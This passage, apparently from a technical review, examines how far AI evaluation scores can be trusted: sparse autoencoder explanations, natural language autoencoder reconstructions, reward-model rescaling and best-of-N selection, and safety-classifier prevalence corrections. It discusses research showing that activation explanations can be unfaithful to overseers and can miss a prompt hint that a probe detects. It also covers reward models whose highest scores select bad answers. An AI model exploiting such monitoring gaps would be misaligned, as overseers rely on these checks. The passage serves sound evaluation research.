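Chen concludes that little can be learned about the explanations from the level of these scores, but that the results don't show published rankings to be wrong. Jev's scores for the 49 latents on the stored texts and on the random windows had a rank correlation of 0.73, so the order was largely the same. However, the main test for harm to rankings was weak. When Chen deliberately added a clue to real data, it raised the scores but hardly changed the order, so it is unknown whether the test would have caught a real reordering.

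Chen also rescored two sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, for which Paulo and colleagues had published fuzzing scores of 0.76 and 0.73. Removing the clues in the marks changed the gap by only 0.004. But Llama's scores reversed the published order both with and without the clues, by a margin small enough to be chance. A published gap of 0.03 may not mean much, even if the clues didn't cause it.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, give a better reason to doubt small gaps. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the explanations, and the wording of the explanations. Together, these choices caused more variation in scores than the design of the sparse autoencoder, for every score and both language models they tested. For simulation scores on Pythia 160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59%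 of the variance and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%.

They also measured whether the same latents keep getting high scores, using the *intraclass correlation*:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between latents}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between latents}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within latents}}}$$

It is 1 if each latent gets the same score every time and about 0 if the differences between latents don't persist. Estimates can come out slightly negative. The results for Pythia 160M were:

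| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The average scores hid most of this instability. Across four collections of texts, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. But the ten latents with the highest detection scores differed between random draws, overlapping only about as much as expected by chance. A single run is therefore not a reliable way to pick a well-explained latent to study, even if the autoencoder's average score is stable.

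Some disagreement between collections of texts may be real, since a latent can behave differently on computer code and on encyclopedia articles. That doesn't explain the disagreement between the Pile and C4, which van der Ben and colleagues both describe as general web text.

The near-zero figures for simulation are hard to reconcile with Chen's rank correlation of 0.73. The two studies used different autoencoders and simulators, and Chen kept the explanations fixed, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. The studies also tested for different problems. The method of van der Ben and colleagues can't detect a clue that is present in every version of a test, because it causes no variation between versions.

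### Random networks as a baseline

Another check is to score explanations of a network that has learned nothing. According to Chen's summary, Heap and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that sparse autoencoders score about as well on random networks as on trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders with random latent directions also got about the same interpretability scores as fully trained ones, and their partly random autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones on causal editing.

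The explanations may still be correct. Different words produce different inputs even in a random network, so a latent could respond to a single word. An explanation that names this word would be correct and would deserve a high score. It would also pass a shuffle control, because another latent's explanation would predict the wrong word.

The shuffle control tests whether the score depends on having the right explanation, while the random network tests whether it depends on anything the network learned. A claim that an autoencoder has found concepts the model uses needs to pass both tests. For a claim that a latent fires on a particular word, the shuffle control may be enough.

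### Reconstruction scores

Natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words and then reconstruct it from the description, need a different score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here *h* is the true activation (a list of numbers), $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. This is the forecasters' skill score applied to lists of numbers, so always predicting the average gives a score of 0.

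Because the formula uses squared error, it penalizes a wrong scale, which correlation ignores. A reconstruction with the right direction but twice the right length would have an error equal to the squared length of the activation. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1 before training, and Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the reconstructor's output also has length 1. The squared error is then $2-2\cos\theta$, where *θ* is the angle between the two, so the score depends only on direction.

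Some researchers report the cosine itself, which has no built-in comparison with the average. If all activations point in roughly similar directions, a reconstruction will have a high cosine even with the activation from a different text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* corrects for this by calculating the average cosine between reconstructions and mismatched activations, called the floor, and rescaling:

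$$\tilde r=\frac{\cos(\hat h,h)-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}$$

With a floor of 0.6, for example, the correction changes a cosine of 0.9 to 0.75. A published autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.84 after this correction, so its descriptions clearly contained information about the particular activation.

The individual claims in those descriptions did much worse. The study replaced 1,517 claims, one at a time, with false alternatives and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of the replacements made a clear difference. This is a lower bound, because a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the reconstruction also held up under paraphrasing and got much worse when the study masked the content words, which suggests that it depended mostly on the general subject of the text. A description that gets the subject right will easily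 score above a floor calculated from unrelated texts.

### Comparing closely matched texts

A harder test uses mismatched explanations from similar texts. Lek and colleagues give the example of "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They asked a judge model a question about the text, such as who lent the book, and compared the probability it gave the correct answer *y* with each explanation:

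$$\log\frac{p(y\mid\text{matched explanation})}{p(y\mid\text{explanation of the similar text})}$$

An explanation that says only that someone lent a book scores zero. Across 12 sets of questions and three language models, the score rose from about 0.6 to 1.1 at the start of training to 1.2 to 2.4 within a few hundred steps. The later scores mean that the matched explanation typically made the correct answer about 3 to 11 times as probable. Training therefore adds information about the specific text.

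It also adds false claims. In four published autoencoders, between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three models, an index of unsupported claims and bad writing rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so this doesn't show that better reconstruction requires false claims. A training method that rewards more than a single best reconstruction kept much of the added information and limited the growth in false claims.

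Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a reader could use the explanations to tell true from false. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a short true account and then changed one or two claims to make false ones. Judges ranked the accounts using different evidence. The score is the share of the distance between the result with shuffled evidence and a perfect ranking:

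$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{score with shuffled evidence}}{1-\text{score with shuffled evidence}}$$

The shuffled result matters because a true account may sound more natural than a false one, so a judge could pick it without any evidence.

For Qwen 2.5 7B, the gain was 58% to 74% when the task was to identify which conversation an account described. When a judge model used the explanations to tell the true account from altered ones, the gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. With the transcript, the judge's gain was 92% to 100%. The explanations were therefore good enough to find the right conversation but mostly too inaccurate to check a claim about it.

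Denamganaï also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which can't be determined from the transcript. A simple classifier trained on the activations could detect when it had, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

No reconstruction score could have revealed these failures. Denamganaï proves this by supposing that the describing model consistently swaps the meanings of words, for instance writing "cat" for "dog", and that the reconstructor swaps them back. Every reconstruction stays the same, but the descriptions give a human reader false information.

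*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) came close to this extreme with an autoencoder whose training began with deliberately false descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal autoencoder. Yet a judge model found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, and only 7.6% of the normal one's. Both usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough for much of the reconstruction.

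Training did remove useless text. In another version, every initial description ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and training removed it within 100 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it couldn't help reconstruct any of them. A false statement that varies with the activation can help, in which case there is no training pressure to remove it.

A rising reconstruction score is a bad guide to when to stop training. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether explanations revealed the period in which a book was written or the method a model used to solve a maths problem. Performance on both tests improved during the first 100 training steps and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. Adding 50 steps in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones made the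 explanations substantially more accurate. Applying this reward throughout training made them vague.

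## Rescaling the scores of reward models

When researchers use a judge's verdicts as a training reward, as in the experiment that rewarded true claims in explanations, the size of the scores can matter as well as their order. This also applies to reward models, whose scores have no natural unit. Rescaling the scores may have no effect, or it may change what a model learns or which answers pass a test.

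### Why rewards have no natural scale

Bradley–Terry training compares two answers to the same prompt and determines only the difference between their rewards. A reward model could add a different constant to its rewards on each prompt and fit the data equally well. A reward of 7 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore doesn't show that the first answer is better.

The spread of the rewards is only slightly better defined. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the human choice. If people pick one of two answers 75% of the time, the loss is lowest when the rewards differ by 1.1. But if a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, larger differences always lower the loss, from 0.127 at a difference of 2 to 0.018 at a difference of 4. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove the same for two losses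 that use graded preferences such as "slightly better". Without a penalty on large values, these losses have no finite best solution. So the spread depends on details such as the strength of the penalty and the length of training.

Differences in scale make the size of errors hard to compare between reward models. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, Afsharrad and colleagues' method made 282 errors and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model made 433. When the worse answer won, its average margin was 0.5 with their method and 3.8 with the ordinary model, which they describe as an 87% reduction. But their method penalizes large values and the ordinary model doesn't, so all of its margins may be smaller, including those where the better answer won. The drop in the number of errors is safer to rely on because it doesn't depend on scale.

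### What rescaling does to each use

| Use | Adding a constant on each prompt | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number | Applying an increasing curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | No effect | No effect | No effect, unless it creates ties |
| Reinforcement learning | No effect on the ideal result | Changes how far the model moves from its starting point | Changes which answers gain most |
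| Adding several rewards | No effect on the order within a prompt | Changes a reward's weight if applied to that reward alone | Can change the order |
| Fixed pass mark | Changes who passes | Changes who passes | Changes who passes |

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty *β* for moving away from the starting model. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, give the standard formula for the ideal result:

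$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's probability of answer *y* to prompt *x*, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant to every reward on a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, because $Z(x)$ cancels it out. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving *β*. If two answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0, a *β* of 0.5 makes the first 7 times as likely as the second. Doubling the rewards makes it 55 times as likely.

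Multiplying the reward by a different number on each prompt determines which prompts the model learns most from. Matrenok and colleagues show this for *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. Training for pass@k has the same ideal result as ordinary training with the reward on each prompt multiplied by $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$, where $p^*$ is the ideal model's chance of answering correctly. For *k* = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 when that chance is 10%, 0.5 when it is 50% and 0.004 when it is 90%. Training therefore concentrates on hard prompts, even though the multiplier doesn't change how the answers to each prompt are ranked.

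When developers add rewards together, the reward with the largest spread has the most influence. Standardizing each reward first gives them equal influence, but this isn't always an improvement. If one standardized reward correlates at 0.6 with quality and the other is pure noise, their sum correlates at only 0.42.

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, trained language models to write programs that are both correct and fast. They tried giving wrong programs a reward of −1 and correct ones a reward that rose with speed, and they tested three ranges for the correct programs' reward. A narrower range gives speed less weight relative to correctness.

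| Rewards for correct programs | Correct | Correct and among the fastest 30% of human solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 47.6% | 12.7% |
| 0.33 to 1 | 47.1% | 10.7% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 46.4% | 10.4% |

Reducing the weight of speed made the programs slower without making more of them correct. Adding separate rewards for correctness and speed worked badly for Qwen 2.5 7B because fast but wrong programs still received some reward. Only 35.8% of its programs were correct, compared with 46.2% when the reward required both correctness and speed. The harm was smaller for the larger CWM 32B, with 68.3% of programs correct compared with 70.2%.

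### Standardizing within a group of answers

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, generates several answers to each prompt and converts their rewards into *advantages*:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The formula applies a separate affine rescaling to each prompt's scores.

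In the example below, the answers to prompt 1 differ in quality, and their rewards reflect this. The answers to prompt 2 are all equally good, and their rewards differ only by noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Answer | Reward, prompt 1 | Reward, prompt 2 | Advantage, both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 5.016 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 4.993 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 5.004 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 4.986 | −1.4 |
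| 5 | 5.9 | 5.009 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 4.997 | −0.3 |
| 7 | 3.8 | 4.988 | −1.2 |
| 8 | 5.7 | 5.007 | 0.7 |

The training algorithm uses only the last column, so noise changes the model as strongly as real differences do. If the algorithm subtracted the mean without dividing, the advantages on prompt 2 would be 100 times smaller than those on prompt 1.

Chambon and colleagues subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, partly because a single fluctuation in a program's measured run time could create a false difference within a group. Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and only one of 16 programs passes. With division, that program has an advantage of 3.9, compared with 1 for each passing program when half pass. Without division, the figures are 0.94 and 0.5. Division would therefore give a program that passed by luck much more influence.

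Leaving out the division causes a problem if the spread of a reward model's scores varies between prompts for no good reason, because the prompts with the widest spread then dominate training. Dividing all advantages by a single standard deviation calculated over many prompts gives them a common unit without enlarging the noise on prompt 2, but it doesn't correct arbitrary differences in spread between prompts.

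### Percentile rewards

Another option is to replace a reward by its percentile among reference answers to the same prompt. Matrenok and colleagues use answers from the starting model:

$$F_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)=P\big(R(x,y')\le r\big)$$

Converting a raw reward to its percentile among the rewards of reference answers is quantile normalization with a uniform distribution from 0 to 1 as the target. The percentile is easier to interpret than the raw reward because it is the chance that the answer scores at least as high as a random reference answer.

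But percentiles discard the size of the differences, as standardizing does. If the eight answers in the example serve as their own reference set, the rewards on both prompts run from 0.125 to 1. A percentile also depends on the reference answers, so replacing them with better ones lowers every reward.

Chambon and colleagues compared programs with human solutions to the same problem. This makes sense because a run time that is good for one problem may be bad for another. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 7B wrote a program that was correct and fast enough to rank in the fastest 30% of human solutions.

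| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | 9.3% |
| Correctness and raw run time | 10.9–11.1% |
| Correctness and speed percentile | 12.7% |
| Correct and in the fastest 30%, yes or no | 19.1% |

Most of the gain came from turning the percentile into a yes-or-no reward. Chambon and colleagues think coarser rewards remove some of the timing noise. The last reward also closely resembles the test, which could explain its success, but the same model came within one point of the best result on 52 of 60 variants of the evaluation.

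### Thresholds for graded preferences

Some datasets record how strongly people prefer one answer to another, for example on a seven-level scale from −3 to 3. A developer can fit thresholds that convert reward differences into these levels. Afsharrad and colleagues tested two methods on 448 pairs of answers. One fits the thresholds to a finished reward model, and the other trains the rewards and thresholds together.

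| Method | Mean absolute error | Exact match | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled Bradley–Terry, thresholds fitted afterwards | 2.67 | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Margin Bradley–Terry, thresholds fitted afterwards | 2.18 | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft labels, thresholds fitted afterwards | 1.73 | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Rewards and thresholds trained together | 1.06 | 29.7% | 72.5% |

Joint training has an advantage over any later correction because it can change the rewards themselves. Thresholds fitted after training must give the same level to any two pairs with equal reward differences.

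Still, the thresholds fitted afterwards did so badly that something else may have gone wrong. Picking one of seven levels at random matches the label 14.3% of the time, whatever the labels are, so two of the three fits did worse than random. Always answering 0 would have given an error below 2.67 unless at least two thirds of the labels were −3 or 3. Afsharrad and colleagues report an exact match of about 55% for their own method on validation data, far above the 29.7% here. The comparison supports joint training, but it probably exaggerates its advantage over a well-fitted correction.

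### Training with random rewards

Standardizing makes useless rewards look informative, and useless rewards can also improve a model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Someone who saw only the gain from random rewards could easily conclude that those rewards measured correctness.

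The effect is much less general than this example suggests. Random rewards hardly helped Llama and OLMo 2 models or made them worse, and most of the gains disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems. Researchers disagree about the cause:

- Some blame memorization. When given 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops this explanation by looking for the layers through which training activates memorized answers.
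- Others point to *clipping*, a limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability. It may favour habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code.
- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

Memorization can't explain all the gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and rewarded answers by coin toss. They prove that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Yet one checkpoint of OLMo 2, saved partway through its training, improved by an average of 26.8 points from a starting accuracy of 13.5%.

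The eight runs behind this average varied widely, and only four reached between 59% and 77.5%. Across 12 checkpoints from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

Mao and colleagues also trained two checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9, so the gain depended partly on the model. The prompt mattered too. When they replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

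Better test results after training are therefore weak evidence that a reward is informative. Training with the rewards shuffled among the answers to each prompt can test this directly, because shuffling keeps the advantages just as large but breaks their link to the answers. The reward is informative to the extent that the original rewards improve results more than the shuffled ones, averaged over several runs of each because single runs vary so much.

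### What best-of-N selects

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a standard identity for the average true quality of the answer that best-of-N selects:

$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

*Q(u)* is the average true quality of answers at score percentile *u*. The factor $Nu^{N-1}$ arises because any of the *N* answers can score highest, and the other *N* − 1 must all score below it. A correction that preserves the order of answers within each prompt does not change $V(N)$.

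The share of selected answers that score in the top 1% is $1-0.99^N$, which rises from 4% for *N* = 4 to 47% for *N* = 64. The table compares two reward models. In the first, an answer's quality equals its score percentile. The same is true of the second, except that answers in its top 1% are worthless.

| N | Selections from the top 1% | Average quality, sound model | Average quality, faulty model |
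|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.00 | 0.08 |

With the faulty model, quality peaks at 0.81 for *N* = 9 or 10 and then falls. The usual tests of a reward model could easily miss the fault. Only 2% of random pairs contain an answer from the top 1%, so the fault lowers accuracy on pairs by at most two points.

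### When more candidates make the result worse

Gui and colleagues simulated reward models by adding random errors to the true quality. The result depends on how common very large errors are:

| Errors | As N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Quality keeps rising |
| Laplace, with more large errors than normal | Quality levels off |
| Heavy-tailed, with many extreme errors | Quality rises at first, then returns to that of a random answer |
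| Normal, but larger for bad answers | Quality can fall below that of a random answer |

When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from a good answer. Quality can therefore fall even if the model ranks answers well overall. In one simulation where this happened, the model still ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

The team then tested real reward models on 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem. The clearest failure came from Tulu-3 8B when it scored answers without the question. The share of correct selections peaked at *N* = 4 and was 6.0 points lower at *N* = 256. Answers in the top 1% of scores were 3.1 points less likely to be correct than the average answer. With the question included, they were 5.4 points more likely to be correct, and the share of correct selections showed no clear decline.

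Removing the question also changed the chat format, so the missing question may not have caused the decline. When Gui and colleagues hid the question but kept the format, the decline was too small to distinguish from chance. Another reward model, Skywork Qwen3-4B, showed no decline without the question.

A broader test used 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was better than average. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. With Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one about 17 percentage points less often than choosing at random.

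Gui and colleagues propose a *tail audit*, which compares the true quality of the highest-scoring answers with that of all answers. They used half of the data to choose a limit on *N* and the other half to check whether the limit helped. Three statistics predicted when it would:

| Statistic | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Tail audit | 0.983 |
| Accuracy at ranking pairs | 0.972 |
| Spread of the highest scores, without labels | 0.355 |

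The tail audit did about as well as ranking accuracy. The difference between them could easily be chance, since a limit clearly helped in only nine of 130 tests. The audit has the practical advantage of showing which values of *N* are risky. The third statistic, which uses only the marginal distribution, did worse than random guessing.

For the six combinations that failed the audit, limiting *N* raised the share of correct answers by an average of 9.2 points. A method that chooses less strictly among the top answers did equally well. The audit needs answers whose true quality is known, and a pool of 32 answers per prompt can't show what happens at *N* = 64.

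### A correction that moves a pass mark

Chambon and colleagues had to compare newly measured run times with human run times that they had stored earlier, when the servers ran at a different speed. They re-ran human programs for 33 problems and fitted an affine correction:

$$\text{corrected time}=0.63\times\text{stored time}+0.053\text{ seconds}$$

This correction keeps the human programs in the same order but changes a new program's rank among them, because the formula adjusts only the human times.

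Small errors in the fit can have large effects on percentiles. The generated programs used for this check had an average percentile of 48 with fresh human times, where 0 is fastest, and 68 with uncorrected times. Multiplying the stored times by a constant explained 90% of the variance in fresh times but moved the average percentile to 86, even further from 48. The affine correction explained 99% of the variance and gave an average percentile of 39.

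The team then trained 16 versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, using eight slightly different corrections in the reward, and scored the results with ten corrections. The main measure was the share of programs that were correct and fast enough to rank among the fastest 10% of human solutions. Changing the correction used in training moved this share by about 1 to 3 points, while changing the correction used in scoring lowered one model's share by 35 points, from 41.1% to 5.8%. The models' ranking stayed mostly the same.

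Chambon and colleagues suggest that the training correction matters little because GRPO compares answers within a group, so a shift common to all of them partly cancels. That is plausible, but another reason may be that the corrections in training and scoring covered different ranges. A stored time of 0.1 seconds, about the median for these tests, became 0.114 to 0.121 seconds in training and 0.099 to 0.120 seconds in scoring. The share fell only from 41.1% to 39.0% as the scoring correction lowered this time from 0.120 to 0.113 seconds, nearly the same range as in training. Most of the drop came from stricter corrections. For tests of half a second or longer, the two ranges were about equally wide, so the difference in range may not be the whole explanation.

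The same model scored only 6.0% in the study's main results, which used a different correction and new timings. These percentages mean little unless the reader knows which correction was used, but comparisons between models scored the same way are much more reliable.

### What to report

Every report should give the rescaling formula and name the answers that supplied its mean, spread or percentiles. The other information depends on the use:

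- For best-of-N, report the true quality of the selected answers at every *N* up to the one in use, including *N* = 1, which is random selection. The number of answers per prompt should be at least as large as the highest *N*.
- For reinforcement learning, give the typical spread of raw rewards within a group and the size of the noise, which developers can estimate by scoring the same answers again with small irrelevant changes. Report the share of groups whose spread is no larger than the noise, and the results of several training runs with shuffled rewards.
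- When adding rewards, state the weight and spread of each one, and show how the result changes without it.
- For a fixed pass mark, report the pass rate under every plausible correction as well as the best-fitting one, and score all models with the same correction.

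## Safety classifiers: the right rate and the wrong cases

A company deciding whether to release a model mostly needs to know how often it produces harmful outputs. Filtering outputs, or collecting failures for further training, requires knowing which outputs are harmful. Developers often use one classifier both to estimate the rate and to identify individual cases, though it may be good enough for only one of these tasks.

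### Assuming the rate

Base-rate thresholding can't measure how often a model misbehaves, because it takes that rate as an input. If an audit finds that 10% of one model's answers to dangerous requests are harmful, and a team then flags 10% of every new model's answers, each of those models will appear to misbehave 10% of the time.

Keeping the first model's cut-off is better, but the share of flagged answers still understates any change in the rate of harmful answers. Suppose the classifier flags 50% of harmful answers and 5.6% of harmless ones at this cut-off. If the rate of harmful answers doubles from 10% to 20% with a new model, the classifier flags only 14.4% of that model's answers. If a new model gives no harmful answers, the classifier still flags 5.6%.

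### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A team that knows its classifier's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the flagged share to the prevalence. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let *π* be the prevalence, *p* the flagged share, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. Some flags fall on harmful outputs and others on harmless ones, so

$$p = Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi) = (Se+Sp-1)\,\pi + (1-Sp)$$

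Solving for the prevalence gives

$$\pi = \frac{p+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

If 100 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.9 catches 50 of them and wrongly flags 90 harmless ones, so it flags 14% of all outputs. The correction gives (0.14 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.5 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.04/0.4 = 10%, which is the true rate. Yet only 50 of the 140 flags (36%) are correct, and the classifier misses the other 50 harmful outputs.

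### A nearly exact rate with 9% of the labels wrong

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this correction in a security survey of 31,132 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an AI agent new abilities. A scanner that combined fixed search patterns with language models flagged 26.1% of the skills as vulnerable. Two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. The scanner flagged 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones (82.5%) and passed 129 of the other 137 (94.2%). With these values, the corrected rate is 26.5%.

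The two rates are close because the errors almost cancel. About 4.6% of all skills are vulnerable ones the scanner misses, and about 4.3% are harmless ones it flags. About 9% of skills, or nearly 2,800, therefore have the wrong label. A marketplace that deleted every flagged skill would remove roughly 1,300 harmless ones and keep roughly 1,400 vulnerable ones.

Rewording the language model's prompt also changed the verdict on 18 of 200 skills, but Liu and colleagues estimate that such changes could move the overall rate by only about 1.4 percentage points.

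The reported 95% interval for the corrected rate is 23.1% to 30.2%. Applying the usual variance formula to the published counts gives a somewhat wider interval, from about 21% to 31%. Hand-labelling 200 random skills without a scanner would have given a margin of about 6 points either side, so the scanner added some precision.

### A new attack doubles the estimate

The correction depends on error rates that someone measured earlier, often on different outputs. Suppose a new attack makes the model produce garbled text that looks suspicious but is harmless, and the classifier's specificity falls from 0.9 to 0.85. The prevalence is still 10%. The classifier now flags 50 harmful and 135 harmless outputs per 1,000, or 18.5%. A team that still uses the old specificity gets

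$$\frac{0.185+0.9-1}{0.5+0.9-1} = 0.21$$

It would report that the attack doubled the rate of harmful outputs, when the only thing that changed was the classifier's accuracy.

The denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often. If the true specificity is lower than the assumed one by *δ*, the estimate is too high by $(1-\pi)\delta/J$. If the true sensitivity is lower by *δ*, the estimate is too low by $\pi\delta/J$. In the example, a 5-point fall in specificity adds 11 points to the estimate, while a 5-point fall in sensitivity would subtract about 1. When harm is uncommon, it is therefore much more important to measure specificity well than sensitivity.

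### Small denominators and prediction-powered inference

Ordinary sampling error grows in the same way. With a very large number of classified outputs and *m* randomly chosen anchors, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{\pi\,Se(1-Se)+(1-\pi)\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m}}$$

As *J* approaches zero, the classifier flags harmful and harmless outputs at almost the same rate. A tiny error in the specificity then looks the same as a large change in prevalence.

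*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) avoids the division. It takes the flagged share of all outputs and adds the average difference between the human label and the flag on the anchors. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels instead:

$$\hat\pi = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat p-\bar x)$$

Here $\bar y$ is the share of anchors that humans labelled harmful, $\bar x$ is the share of anchors that the classifier flagged, and $\hat p$ is the share of all outputs that it flagged. If the classifier flagged 16% of the anchors but only 14% of all outputs, the anchors probably contain too many harmful outputs, so the method lowers $\bar y$ a little, by an amount that depends on *λ*. Setting *λ* to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the classifier.

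The table gives each method's standard error in percentage points, for a prevalence of 10%, a specificity of 0.9 and 200 random anchors. The 200 human labels alone give a standard error of 2.1 points.

| Sensitivity | *J* | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ with the best *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 11 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 22 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

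For the classifier in the main example, the Rogan–Gladen interval would run from about zero to 21%. The team would get a much better estimate by averaging its 200 labels and ignoring the classifier.

The order of the columns is expected from theory. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with randomly chosen anchors, PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen for every imperfect judge that does better than chance. They also prove that no standard method does better than PPI++ with the best *λ* when the labels are yes or no.

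### When a classifier beats human labels alone

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the condition for Rogan–Gladen. If sensitivity and specificity both equal *q*, the corrected rate is more precise than the same number of human labels only when

$$\pi(1-\pi) \ge \frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2}$$

*q* has to be at least 85% at a prevalence of 50%, 93% at 10%, and 99% at 1%. Seven judge models failed the test on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini passed on the AlpacaEval benchmark, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

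PPI++ can't do worse than human labels alone in large samples, because *λ* can be zero. With few labels it can, because *λ* is itself an estimate. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for Claude Opus 4 against three other models, using 41 to 49 human votes as anchors for each pair. The judges were weak, with a *J* of 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals for the win rate had these widths:

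| Method | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 |

A Rogan–Gladen interval 0.96 wide excludes almost no possible values. By the standard formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide, so these judges don't seem to have narrowed even the PPI++ interval.

### Which correction survives which change

PPI is more precise, but it needs anchors from the same population as the outputs. With old anchors, the two methods fail in different situations. The table continues the earlier example, with anchors from when the prevalence was 10%.

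| Change since then | Flagged | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Prevalence doubles | 18% | 20% | 14% | 11% | 20% |
| Specificity falls to 0.85 | 18.5% | 21% | 14.5% | 11% | 10% |

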